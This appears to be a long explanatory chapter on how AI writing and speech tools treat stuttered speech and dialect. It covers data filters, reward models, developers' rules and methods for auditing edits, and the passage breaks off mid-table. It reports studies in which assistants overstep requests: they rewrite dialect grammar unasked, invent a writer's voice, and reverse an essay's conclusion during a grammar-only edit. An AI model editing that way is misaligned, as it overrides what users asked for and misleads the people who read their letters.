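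Morag's employer would still be wrong to refuse her the filter for that reason. It would be overruling her for her own good, much as the oralists overruled deaf children. Pressure does affect what the employer may infer from her choice. Heavy use of a filter may show only that callers are impatient, so the company should also deal with the callers, perhaps with a recorded message asking them to give people time to speak. Filters also affect people who don't use them, who will stand out more once most people who stutter do. Cartwright quotes Clare's warning not to mistake individual comfort for "collective liberation". That is a reason for companies to make unfiltered speech easier, but a poor reason to deny Morag a filter that makes her afternoon bearable.

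Respecting choice also means leaving people the tools they want. Shew describes an Australian woman with severe epilepsy whose brain implant warned her of seizures, so she could plan her days and drive again. The company behind the implant ran out of money, and she had to have it removed even though she had pleaded to keep it.

The argument from relief also does not carry over easily to software. Treatment may reduce pain, and therapy may make speaking less of a strain. Deleting "d-d-" from a transcript does neither, because Morag has already done the work of speaking. At most it spares her some worry about how readers will judge her, or makes the page quicker to read. Those benefits are real but depend on what she worries about and who the readers are. A supplier therefore has no grounds to assume that she has chosen a clean transcript just because she has the right to.

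### What "Cripping AI" asks of developers

"Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed. To crip something is to expose what it treats as normal and rethink it from disabled people's experience. Tang and colleagues offer three tenets for doing this with AI, as a starting point and not a fixed method.

1. Expose disability politics. Developers should ask how their system sorts people into normal and disabled, and whose standard it applies.

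2. Honour "cripistemologies", the knowledge people gain from living with a disability. Many navigation systems, for instance, steer blind users through the widest open space, although objects along the way help them work out where they are.

3. Respect "crip labor", the work disabled people do to make things accessible. A recogniser that adapts to an unusual voice may be more accurate, but its user often has to record the training samples herself.

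Tang and colleagues' case study on stuttering draws on work at AImpower.org, a nonprofit that works with people who stutter, and begins with the system's purpose. Developers have usually aimed for fluency, and some captioning systems remove stuttered speech by default. Tang and colleagues want developers to aim for the speaker's comfort and dignity instead, which for many people who stutter would include the option of verbatim captions.

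A new aim requires different recordings. Researchers have often collected stuttered speech by asking people to read aloud in a laboratory, but stuttering varies with the listener, the purpose and the place. The AImpower.org team recorded people who stutter having unscripted conversations with one another and dictating voice commands, because their colleagues who stutter said these situations matter most with speech technology.

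Labels also change when people who stutter do the annotating. Clinicians often rate a stutter by counting and timing the moments they can hear, and developers have adopted this method. But a speaker who feels a block coming may swap in another word and sound fluent, and a fluent speaker may pause on purpose. When annotators who stutter reviewed a widely cited English dataset, they disagreed with the existing labels in more than a quarter of the clips. They had attended to breathing, tone and pace, while other annotators relied on more obvious sounds. An annotator who stutters is still guessing at what another speaker felt, so the result casts doubt on the old labels without proving the new ones right. The team got closer to the speakers' experience by asking them to judge annotations of their own speech. Many developers trim silences from recordings before training, but they have reason to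 stop, since those silences may be blocks.

Finally, developers should report errors separately for different kinds of stutter. Speakers who repeat sounds may find invented words in their captions, while voice assistants tend to cut off speakers who block. Morag could learn little from an average score about which problem to expect. Because listening to one's own stutter can be distressing, the team had people who stutter, or their allies, conduct the interviews so that contributors would get something out of taking part.

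Most of this would improve a recogniser whatever one thinks of crip theory. The theory matters most in choosing the aim, where Tang and colleagues leave a gap. They contrast fluency with comfort, but some people who stutter would be most comfortable if they sounded fluent. They acknowledge that not all disabled people want the word "crip", but say less about people who would rather not have the trait. They favour changing the workplace, for example by helping colleagues understand autistic workers, over having AI advise those workers on fitting in. That may well be the better remedy, but it wouldn't come in time for someone with an interview tomorrow.

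### How far disability resembles dialect

Dialect speakers and people who stutter both face a norm that is treated as neutral. A "neutral" accent is some group's accent, and almost nobody speaks with perfect fluency. Morag's colleagues say "um" too. Software can apply both norms at once, as in the hiring systems Tang and colleagues cite, which favour candidates who speak fluent English in a "standard" accent and keep steady eye contact.

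In both cases, the speaker is also the one expected to adjust. Listeners can learn to follow an unfamiliar accent, as Munro and Derwing found, and they can surely learn to let someone finish a sentence. Flores and Rosa describe professors who heard faults in Estela's Spanish that they could hardly name, an example that would also fit in a book about the social model of disability.

Racism and ableism also share a history. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright described a disease, "drapetomania", that supposedly made enslaved people run away. Leonard Curry's discussion of Clare in Syndicate covers this episode, in which racism and medicine together produced a defect. Both Curry and Clare still decline to treat racism and ableism as analogous. An analogy between two separate groups leaves out people who face both, such as the Black deaf man whose assessors mistook his signing for incoherence.

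The comparison fails because people who stutter have less control over how they speak. Many speakers of African American Language can switch to standard English for an interview, though learning to do so may take years of practice and they may resent having to. A person who stutters can't decide to stop. She can avoid difficult words or say less, but then she spends the interview managing her speech while everyone else is thinking about the questions.

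Stuttering also differs from dialect in the effort and pain it can involve. A dialect feature such as habitual "be" causes no physical strain, and any distress it brings comes from other people. Stuttering can involve physical strain and anxiety, which patient listeners may ease but not always remove. People who want to stop stuttering may therefore be seeking physical relief in part, unlike people who want to lose a dialect.

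The third difference matters most to someone writing software. Speakers of a dialect share a grammar, so a system can check a form against other people's usage, but a stutter has no shared grammar to check against. Morag's stutter is too regular to be a slip and too individual to be a dialect feature, so a tool that recognised only those two categories would misclassify it. Deaf signers have a condition that the law treats as a disability, but they also have languages with their own grammars and dialects, such as Black American Sign Language, which developed under racial segregation.

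Changing "She be working late" can make a true sentence false, whereas cutting a repeated sound usually doesn't change what the words mean. But pauses can matter too. Christopher Constantino, a speech therapist who stutters, says that his pauses and silences are "meaningful and purposeful". A developer can look up what "be" means in a grammar of African American Language, but someone has to ask the speaker what a pause meant, or ask Morag whether she wants her stutter in the minutes.

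## Finding where a model's preferred way of speaking comes from

Morag's email assistant learned to prefer "needs to be sorted" to "needs sorted" in training, probably without anyone at the company that built it writing a rule against the shorter form. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, filter it, and train a model on what remains. They then adjust the model using people's judgements and written rules about how it should behave. A developer who wants the assistant to leave Morag's grammar alone has to know which of these stages to change, because a better filter won't help much if the preference comes from the judgements.

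### Which text gets through the filters

Much of the web is text that developers don't want a model to learn from, such as privacy notices repeated across thousands of sites. They therefore use quality filters, programs that score each page, so they can drop the low scorers. This requires them to decide what counts as quality. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit as examples of good text.

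Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. It uses the words and short phrases on a page to estimate how likely the page is to belong with the good examples rather than with a random sample of the web. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was large, in a city, or in an area with expensive houses and many graduates. Each effect was small. A one-point increase in the average score was associated with a doubling of house prices or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of graduates. Together, the school and neighbourhood measures accounted for 14% of the variation between schools.

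The scores had little to do with factual accuracy or literary merit. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poems scored lower than fan fiction. Among opinion pieces of similar length on similar topics, those containing words like "I" or "you" scored five points lower. Most emails contain such words, so they would tend to score lower too, whatever their grammar.

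GPT-3's filter is now old, and later studies of filtering have had more mixed results. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. They expected the filters to keep more pages by organisations, which can afford editors, but the filters kept more pages by individuals. The filters meant to remove languages other than English did more obvious damage. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as a page from northern Europe, although the researchers had already limited the collection to pages that looked English. These filters gave low scores to some pages that mixed languages and to others that were in English but full of foreign names.

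*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared how 16 filters scored web pages in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the paper's term for the standard variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language. Two of the other three had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so a filter that treats formal writing as good doesn't always penalize dialect.

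They also estimated how much African American Language public collections of training text contain. In most of them, it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. The lowest figure was 0.0009%, for FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the pages from FineWeb that score as educational. FineWeb itself had about 0.03%.

These figures come from an automatic detector trained on tweets, which produces many false positives. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection, they found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts the detector was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The speakers thought about half of the texts with these features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some of the rest came from companies' social media accounts, so a model that learns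 African American Language from the web learns it partly from advertisers.

Removing the filters wouldn't fix this. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filtering.

### What current filters reward

In many current filters, a language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learns to copy those grades and then scores the whole collection. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three of these filters by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose by 0.3 to 0.43 points. With a pass mark of 3, the filters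 let through 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages after scoring the originals at 2 or below.

So these filters reward a style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not test dialect, so it is only a reasonable guess that a page containing "needs sorted" would lose points for sounding unlike Wikipedia.

Developers have good reason to keep such filters, since models trained on the selected text tend to do better on standard tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the pages these filters rank highly tend to resemble the tests. Deas and colleagues point out that those tests are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer could lose nearly all of it from the training text without seeing scores drop. The filters are also spreading beyond English. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a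 filter trained only on English examples still improved models tested in English and 20 other languages.

### How a model handles the dialect it does see

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for differences between dialects at each later stage of building a model. Yang compared texts that mean the same thing in standard American English and in another variety, usually African American Language. Some were tweets paired with a standard version written by a person, some were reasoning questions in both varieties, and some were generated using translation rules.

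The first stage is tokenisation, in which a program cuts text into pieces from a fixed list before the model reads it. A common word is often a single piece, while an unusual spelling is often split into several, so "building" might be one piece and "buildin'" three. Tweets in African American Language needed about seven more pieces per hundred words than their standard versions, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer pieces than standard American English.

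Models usually answer more of the reasoning questions correctly in standard English than in the other variety. If tokenisation caused this gap, making models read the questions one character at a time should remove it. Yang tried this with nine models, and it did not close the gap, which widened in five and narrowed in four. The models' internal states also still differed enough between the two varieties that a simple program could use them to identify a question's variety at least 86% of the time. The gap therefore seems to come from what the models have learned rather than from how a tokeniser splits a particular question. However, all nine had been trained with their ordinary tokenisers, so tokenisation may still have done harm during training.

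Yang next examined gradients. During training, a model predicts each piece of text, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct piece more probable. The gradient gives the direction and size of those adjustments, which should be similar for two versions of the same question. Yang compared gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The standard English and African American Language versions of a question averaged 0.35, while two unrelated questions in standard English averaged 0.57. Deleting 15% of a question's characters at random gave 0.36, so by this measure the dialect changed the gradient about as much as those deletions did.

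That comparison may exaggerate the effect. The unrelated questions came from the same benchmark, so they probably shared much of their phrasing and layout, which would make their gradients more alike. Yang also took the measurements on finished models, without training any, so they show how training on a text would adjust the models now, not what happened during their original training.

The measurement closest to Morag's case is how well the models predicted each version. Their average error per piece was about 0.56 nats higher on African American Language, so they typically gave each piece of the standard version about 1.75 times as much probability (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). If that gap held for every piece, a ten-piece sentence would be about 270 times less probable in African American Language than in standard English.

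When an assistant edits a draft, seeing the draft makes the writer's own phrases far more probable than they would otherwise be. The assistant can therefore still keep "she be working late", even if it would find "she is working late" more probable without the draft, but it has to rely more heavily on the draft to do so.

### How a reward model is trained and used

After this first round of training, developers show people a prompt with two replies and ask which reply is better. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any reply a score. In the usual method, the gap between two scores corresponds to how often people would choose one reply over the other:

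P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

People would choose each of two replies half the time if their scores were equal, and the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time if the scores differed by 0.5.

Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score well. An assistant trained only for high scores would learn to exploit quirks in the reward model, so developers also penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The best possible balance between score and penalty has an exact formula:

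π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives reply y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reply's score, and π(y | x) is its probability after training. Engineers call the assistant's probabilities its policy. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose that, when editing Morag's email, the original model is equally likely to write "needs sorted" and "needs to be sorted", and the reward model scores the second version 0.5 higher. With β at 0.25, the gap divided by β is 2, so the trained assistant will favor "needs to be sorted" by odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. It will choose that version 88% of the time, while the people whose choices it learned from would have preferred it only 62% of the time. Training has turned a mild majority preference into a much stronger one. With β at 1, the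 assistant would have chosen "needs to be sorted" 62% of the time, as those people would.

The formula also shows how the stages combine. If web text had already made the original model four times as likely to write "needs to be sorted", the odds after training would be about 30 to 1. If the reward model scored both phrasings equally, the odds would stay at 4 to 1. So showing that a reward model is neutral about dialect doesn't show that the assistant is.

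Real training only approximates the formula, and different reward models use different scales, so a gap of 0.5 may be large in one and trivial in another. A gap can appear even if nobody dislikes Scottish grammar, because people compare whole replies. If the clearer email is also written in more standard English, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for both clarity and standard English.

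Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on people's choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. Researchers can test these assistants as reward models too, because a large increase in a reply's probability during training implies a high score.

### What reward models do with dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models of both kinds. They took a benchmark of 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language. A reward model is accurate on a pair if it gives the better reply the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model gave a refusal the higher score when a prompt in standard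 English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied a number.

All 17 also scored standard replies above their translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large difference. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to steer conversations towards White Mainstream English, whichever variety the user wrote in.

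But the strong preference appeared only on machine-translated text. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Speakers of African American Language had earlier rated text produced with the translation's spelling rules at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have scored the translations lower partly because they were clumsy. The human-written pairs are an imperfect test too, because most were tweets and they had no prompts, whereas reward models are trained to score replies to prompts. The accuracy and steering results rely only on the translated text, so clumsy translation may have affected them as well.

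Yang used a different test on ten reward models, pairing the same correct answer with a question in each variety. Eight of the ten scored the answer differently depending on the question's dialect, but which dialect scored higher varied by subject. On average, answers about algorithms scored higher when the question was in standard English, while answers about logic and planning scored slightly higher when it was in African American Language. All the differences were small. The reward models often penalise dialect in the question, but not consistently.

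Yang got a different result when the reward models scored one-word answers to the question of what is "the greatest thing ever". Words that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored higher on average than words that appeared only in the standard ones, such as "regardless" and "Calculate". These words differ in more than dialect, and some, such as "Calculate", are implausible answers to the question. Still, the result suggests that a reward model could pass a developer's check on a list of dialect words and yet mark down whole texts written in dialect.

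Neither study asked a reward model to judge an edit. The obvious test for Morag's assistant would be to give the reward model her draft, her request for a spelling check, and two possible edits, one that corrects only the spelling and one that also changes "needs sorted". If the reward model scored the second kind of edit higher over many such drafts, the developer would have found a cause it could fix by collecting new judgements from people told to treat unrequested changes as faults.

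### What developers' written rules say about edits

A model's alignment target is the behaviour that its developer's training data, ratings and written rules push it towards. Of these, the rules are the easiest for an outsider to inspect, and they mostly discourage what the assistant did to Morag's email.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the company's rules, listed being "as helpful as possible without overstepping" as a default behaviour. The October 2025 version, which contained the "never overstep" rule, also discussed what can go wrong when a model misunderstands its task, giving the example of an assistant that deletes files when asked to clean up a desktop. Changing someone's grammar when asked only to check spelling is a much milder case of the same mistake.

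OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the rules covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. The update also adds defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

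For Morag, the new principles could conflict. If the assistant has seen "needs sorted" in fifty of her emails, the context suggests that she means to write it. But an assistant that followed "social norms" might decide that an email to a manager calls for standard grammar, especially if it had learned office English from text that included hardly any Scottish offices. A model that follows the principles still has to work out which norms are relevant, and its training affects the answer.

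Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also drops most of the old rules on style. An assistant's style therefore probably depends more on the text and ratings it learned from.

Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a user who wants an essay to flow better but doesn't want radical changes. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on how its model Claude should behave, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Users can therefore cite it when Claude does more than they asked.

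The example would help Morag less because it concerns how much a model changes. Replacing "needs sorted" changes only a few words, and nobody would call that radical. An assistant could keep every edit small and still remove her dialect from every email. A rule to protect it would have to address dialect directly, for instance by telling the model to keep grammar that is regular in the writer's dialect unless she asks for something else.

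Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, says OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Which links in the chain are shown

Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested are more likely to remove African American Language, and public training collections contain very little of it. In experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues and in *Voice Under Revision*, models changed more than people had asked them to. The connection between these findings is an inference, because none of the studies of filters and reward models trained an assistant on more dialect, or with a different reward model, and then counted how often it rewrote people's grammar. Yang acknowledges that the study couldn't identify where the differences enter because it didn't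 train any models. The largest companies' training text is also private, so the public collections are only a guide to it.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tries to infer the cause from how widespread the effect is. It tested ten models from developers in several parts of the world. Nine showed raised negative associations with African American Language when the speaker was described as a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was described as a roommate. None did so for standard English. The study attributes this to the web text the models share. That is plausible, but developers in different countries may also use similar ratings and tuning methods. Negative associations with a speaker are also different from changes to that speaker's writing.

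One of Yang's results suggests that later training can strongly affect which way of speaking a model prefers. In one family of reward models, the version built on an untuned language model scored answers higher when the question was in standard English. The version built on the same model after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, tended to score them lower. Predicting an assistant's habits from its web text alone would therefore be a mistake.

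A developer can find out much more about its own assistant by measuring how probable "needs sorted" and "needs to be sorted" are as continuations of the same draft, first in the original model and then in the trained one. If the standard form is already much more probable in the original model, the developer should look at the text and the filters. If the difference appears only after further training, the ratings are the likelier source, and scoring the two edits with the reward model would help to confirm it. To show that a filter was responsible, the developer would have to train two models that differed only in the filter. That is expensive at full size, though small models might be enough to reveal a large effect.

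Morag's employer can't do any of this, because it has only the finished product. But it can remove its own standing instructions from an assistant and see whether the changes stop. This would probably identify the cause of the chat assistant's changes, since the company told that assistant to keep messages friendly. If the email assistant still changed "needs sorted" without such instructions, the company would have to ask the supplier about it.

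## Measuring how much an assistant changes a person's writing

Morag's employer can give its email assistant a set of drafts and count what it changes. A single change to "needs sorted" might be chance, but if the assistant alters the phrase in forty out of fifty drafts, the company has evidence to show the supplier.

### How to run an audit

Anyone who can use the assistant can follow these steps.

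1. Collect texts that people wrote without AI. Texts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are the safest. They should resemble what the assistant will edit, and enough of them should come from people with the traits at issue for the auditor to report on those people separately. The writers should agree to the use of their texts.

2. Have the assistant edit every text under several instructions, from "fix the grammar only" to "improve this". Use words that a real user would type, and publish them with the results. Run each instruction more than once, because a model may edit the same draft differently the next time.

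3. Have a person edit the same texts under the narrowest instruction. Otherwise nobody can tell how many of the assistant's changes a careful proofreader would also have made. If the texts contain dialect, the proofreader should speak it.

4. Measure style by counting features such as contractions, before and after. Note the direction of each change as well as its size. If an assistant adds as many contractions as it removes, it is inconsistent, but it isn't pushing people towards a norm.

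5. Measure meaning separately. An edit can keep nearly every word and reverse the conclusion, or replace most of the words and keep it. The surest method is to list each text's main claims and have a reader check whether they survive.

6. Ask the writers which changes they wanted, and whether the result still sounds like them.

None of the studies below took all six steps with the same texts, and the missing steps limit what each can show.

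### Cohen's d, worked out for five emails

Suppose the auditor counts the contractions in five of Morag's emails, each 100 words long, before and after the assistant "improves" them.

| Email | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The emails lost an average of two contractions each. To compare that loss with changes in other features, such as word length, the auditor needs a common scale. Cohen's d provides one by dividing the average change by a standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average.

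To find the standard deviation of the changes, take each one's distance from −2, which gives 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1. The squares of these distances add up to 4. Divide that by one less than the number of emails, which gives 1, and take the square root, which is also 1. So

d = −2 / 1 = −2

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whether the sign is plus or minus.

Some researchers divide by the spread of the counts themselves instead. The counts before editing have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 2.5, and the counts after editing have a variance of 3.5. The average of the two is 3, and its square root is about 1.73, so

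d = −2 / 1.73 ≈ −1.15

The same five emails give a d of −2 or −1.15 depending on the method, so an auditor has to state which method she used. The first figure moves further from zero when the assistant changes every email by a similar amount. If the assistant removed exactly two contractions from each email, the changes would have no spread, and d would be infinite. The second figure measures the size of the change relative to the ordinary differences between emails.

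In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen used the first method for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, and the second for ten other markers of style. His averages across all 13 markers therefore mix two scales and are best used as a rough guide.

Reporting the raw change beside d also helps. When the models in that study improved a story, average word length rose by only 8.5%, but d was 1.50 because word length varies little from one story to the next. Contractions fell by 31%, which a reader might well notice before the longer words, but d was only −0.48.

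### Thirteen markers that moved the same way

Van Nuenen's 300 stories averaged 244 words and came from sources including transcripts of people talking on road trips, written recollections and Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second was to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third was simply to rewrite it.

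When asked simply to improve the text, all three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction, and all 39 changes were statistically significant. The table gives averages across the models for nine of the markers. Function words are small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but".

| Marker | Change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
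| Function words | −8% | −1.13 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| Sentence length | +7% | +0.33 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |

The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% before editing to 72% afterwards. One writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds much calmer.

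Leaving out the word "improve" didn't help. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the average d was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite".

The choice of model made more difference. The average d under "improve" was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Even when the prompt didn't mention voice, GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than the other two did when told to preserve it. All three models are now old, so a buyer should test current ones rather than rely on this ranking.

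Contractions fell most in the transcripts of speech (d = −1.15), less in the Reddit posts (−0.53) and hardly at all in the written recollections (−0.11), where GPT-5.4 added a few. Van Nuenen suggests that the models pull both formal and informal texts towards a common register. Morag writes as she talks, so an assistant like these would probably change her emails more than a solicitor's.

The rewrites also became harder to tell apart. A program used style alone to match each rewrite to one of the 300 original stories. It chose the correct original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would have been correct 0.3% of the time.

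The study didn't compare the edits with human ones or test a prompt limited to correcting grammar. Because "improve" and "rewrite" both invite changes, these figures can't show how many of the changes were silent corrections. They do show that the writing shifted in a direction not requested in any prompt, such as using "I" less often.

### Asking the assistant to keep the writer's voice

Many people would try to protect their style by telling the assistant to preserve it. In *Voice Under Revision*, this instruction reduced the average effect size (d) by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to the usual threshold for a large effect (0.8).

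The instruction reduced what the models added more than what they removed. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10% to 15%. The models also removed words like "because" at nearly the same rate as without the instruction, so the narrators explained their reasons less than in the originals.

Contractions are an exception. With the instruction, they returned to roughly their original level, and GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more of them than the writers had. The models may treat contractions as a more obvious sign of a personal voice than pronouns, but the study did not test this.

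When told to preserve the writer's voice, Claude sometimes invented one. One writer described messaging a stranger online whose display name was worrying. Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and several more lines in the style of a literary memoir. Its rewrites were also more alike with the instruction than without it. The effect size (d) for the loss of variety among the stories rose from 0.36 to 0.65, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 0.22.

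A more specific request, such as "correct the spelling and leave my grammar and contractions alone", might do better because it doesn't require the model to identify Morag's voice. Van Nuenen didn't test a prompt like this, so an auditor should add one to the list.

### Writers who were satisfied but had lost their voice

In Abdulhai and colleagues' trial on essays about money and happiness, 45 people wrote without AI and 55 could use a chatbot, GPT-4o mini. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it only lightly, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it for much of the text.

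The heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as those written without AI. A second model sorted the essays by their answer to the question, and the share that stayed neutral was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who had no chatbot. Light users, who mainly looked things up or asked for advice, wrote essays much like those of people who had no chatbot.

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly chose who got the chatbot, but participants decided how heavily to use it, which weakens that result. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more inclined to let a chatbot write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 would avoid this problem, though the many light users would dilute any effect.

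Auditors can draw a more dependable lesson from the questionnaire, which had separate questions about satisfaction and voice. Heavy users were satisfied with essays that sounded less like them. An auditor who asked only about satisfaction, as customer surveys usually do, would have missed the change in voice.

### Three models edit 86 student essays

The heavy users may have lost their voice because they let the chatbot do the writing. To see what happens when a person has already written a draft, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021 for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it, so the collection shows what the writers themselves would have changed.

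The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the first drafts and the experts' comments. They set the models five kinds of task: making a general revision, making a "minimal" edit, revising the grammar, completing an essay from its first paragraph, and expanding on its ideas.

The study used embeddings to measure changes in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision roughly measures how much the content changed. The students' revisions moved their essays' embeddings a short distance in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and nearly all in the same direction, whichever model did the editing.

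Vocabulary also changed more when the models revised the essays than when students did. On a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 for general revisions. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions, while students rarely changed the frequency of any type of word by more than 5%.

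Some edits reversed an argument. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to revise the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer follows, and dropped the "perhaps".

The "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which many people would take as permission to change every sentence, so its results are weak evidence about minimal editing. The grammar prompt ("Revise this essay for grammar") was fair, but in the main analysis it came with the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model that rewrote the argument may have been trying to act on those comments.

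The researchers also ran the grammar prompt without the comments, and the shifts were about a third as large. Gemini's average shift fell from 0.033 to 0.012, and GPT-5 mini's from 0.042 to 0.013. A second embedding program gave larger numbers overall, but it also found a smaller shift for the narrower request. On that measure, GPT-5 mini without comments moved essays by 0.051 under the grammar prompt and by 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt.

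So asking the assistant just to fix grammar limits the change in meaning much better than the headline finding suggests. But the average change can be small even when a few errors are serious. If Morag sends 86 letters about insurance claims and the assistant reverses the conclusion of one, the person who receives that letter gets the wrong conclusion, even if the other 85 are accurate.

### Why one study found changed meaning and the other did not

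Van Nuenen also checked meaning and concluded that the rewrites changed form much more than content. The similarity between a story and its rewrite averaged 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that models significantly alter meaning, even though both studies used the same embedding program, MiniLM-L6-v2.

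The two studies used different baselines. Two random stories in van Nuenen's collection had a similarity of 0.22, so 0.84 is high by comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions, which changed the essays less. Both findings can be true, because an edited essay can be far more similar to its draft than a stranger's essay would be and still differ from it more than the writer's own revision would.

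Embeddings also respond strongly to topic, and "we will pay this claim" has the same topic as "we will not pay this claim". A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an edit preserved the text's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed the students' conclusions, but they support this with examples and don't report how often it happened.

The texts also differed. An edit can soften or reverse the position of an essay for or against self-driving cars, whereas a model can make a story about a break-up much more formal without changing events such as who left whom. But van Nuenen found that narrators in the rewritten stories described less of what they did and saw and looked back on it more, which some people would call a change of meaning.

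The prompts also differed. Van Nuenen told the model to preserve a story's meaning when improving it. The essay prompts did not include this instruction, and the experts' comments encouraged changes to the argument.

An auditor who wants to know whether the meaning changed should therefore check claims one by one. For Morag's letters, these might be only whether the company will pay, how much, and by when.

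### Whether a writer's first language survives

People who learn English as adults often keep habits from their first language long after they stop making obvious mistakes. Researchers can use these habits to test an AI editor. If a program can identify the writer's first language from the original text but not from the edited version, the edit has removed some of those habits.

In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) used 450 essays by learners with nine first languages, 50 for each. Experts had already corrected the essays with as few changes as possible, which provided the human comparison that a grammar check needs. The researchers made three more versions of each essay, masked names, places and foreign words that might reveal the writer's first language, and had GPT-4o guess that language.

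| Version of the essay | First language identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by experts | 85.1% |
| Minimal corrections by a specialised program | 84.2% |
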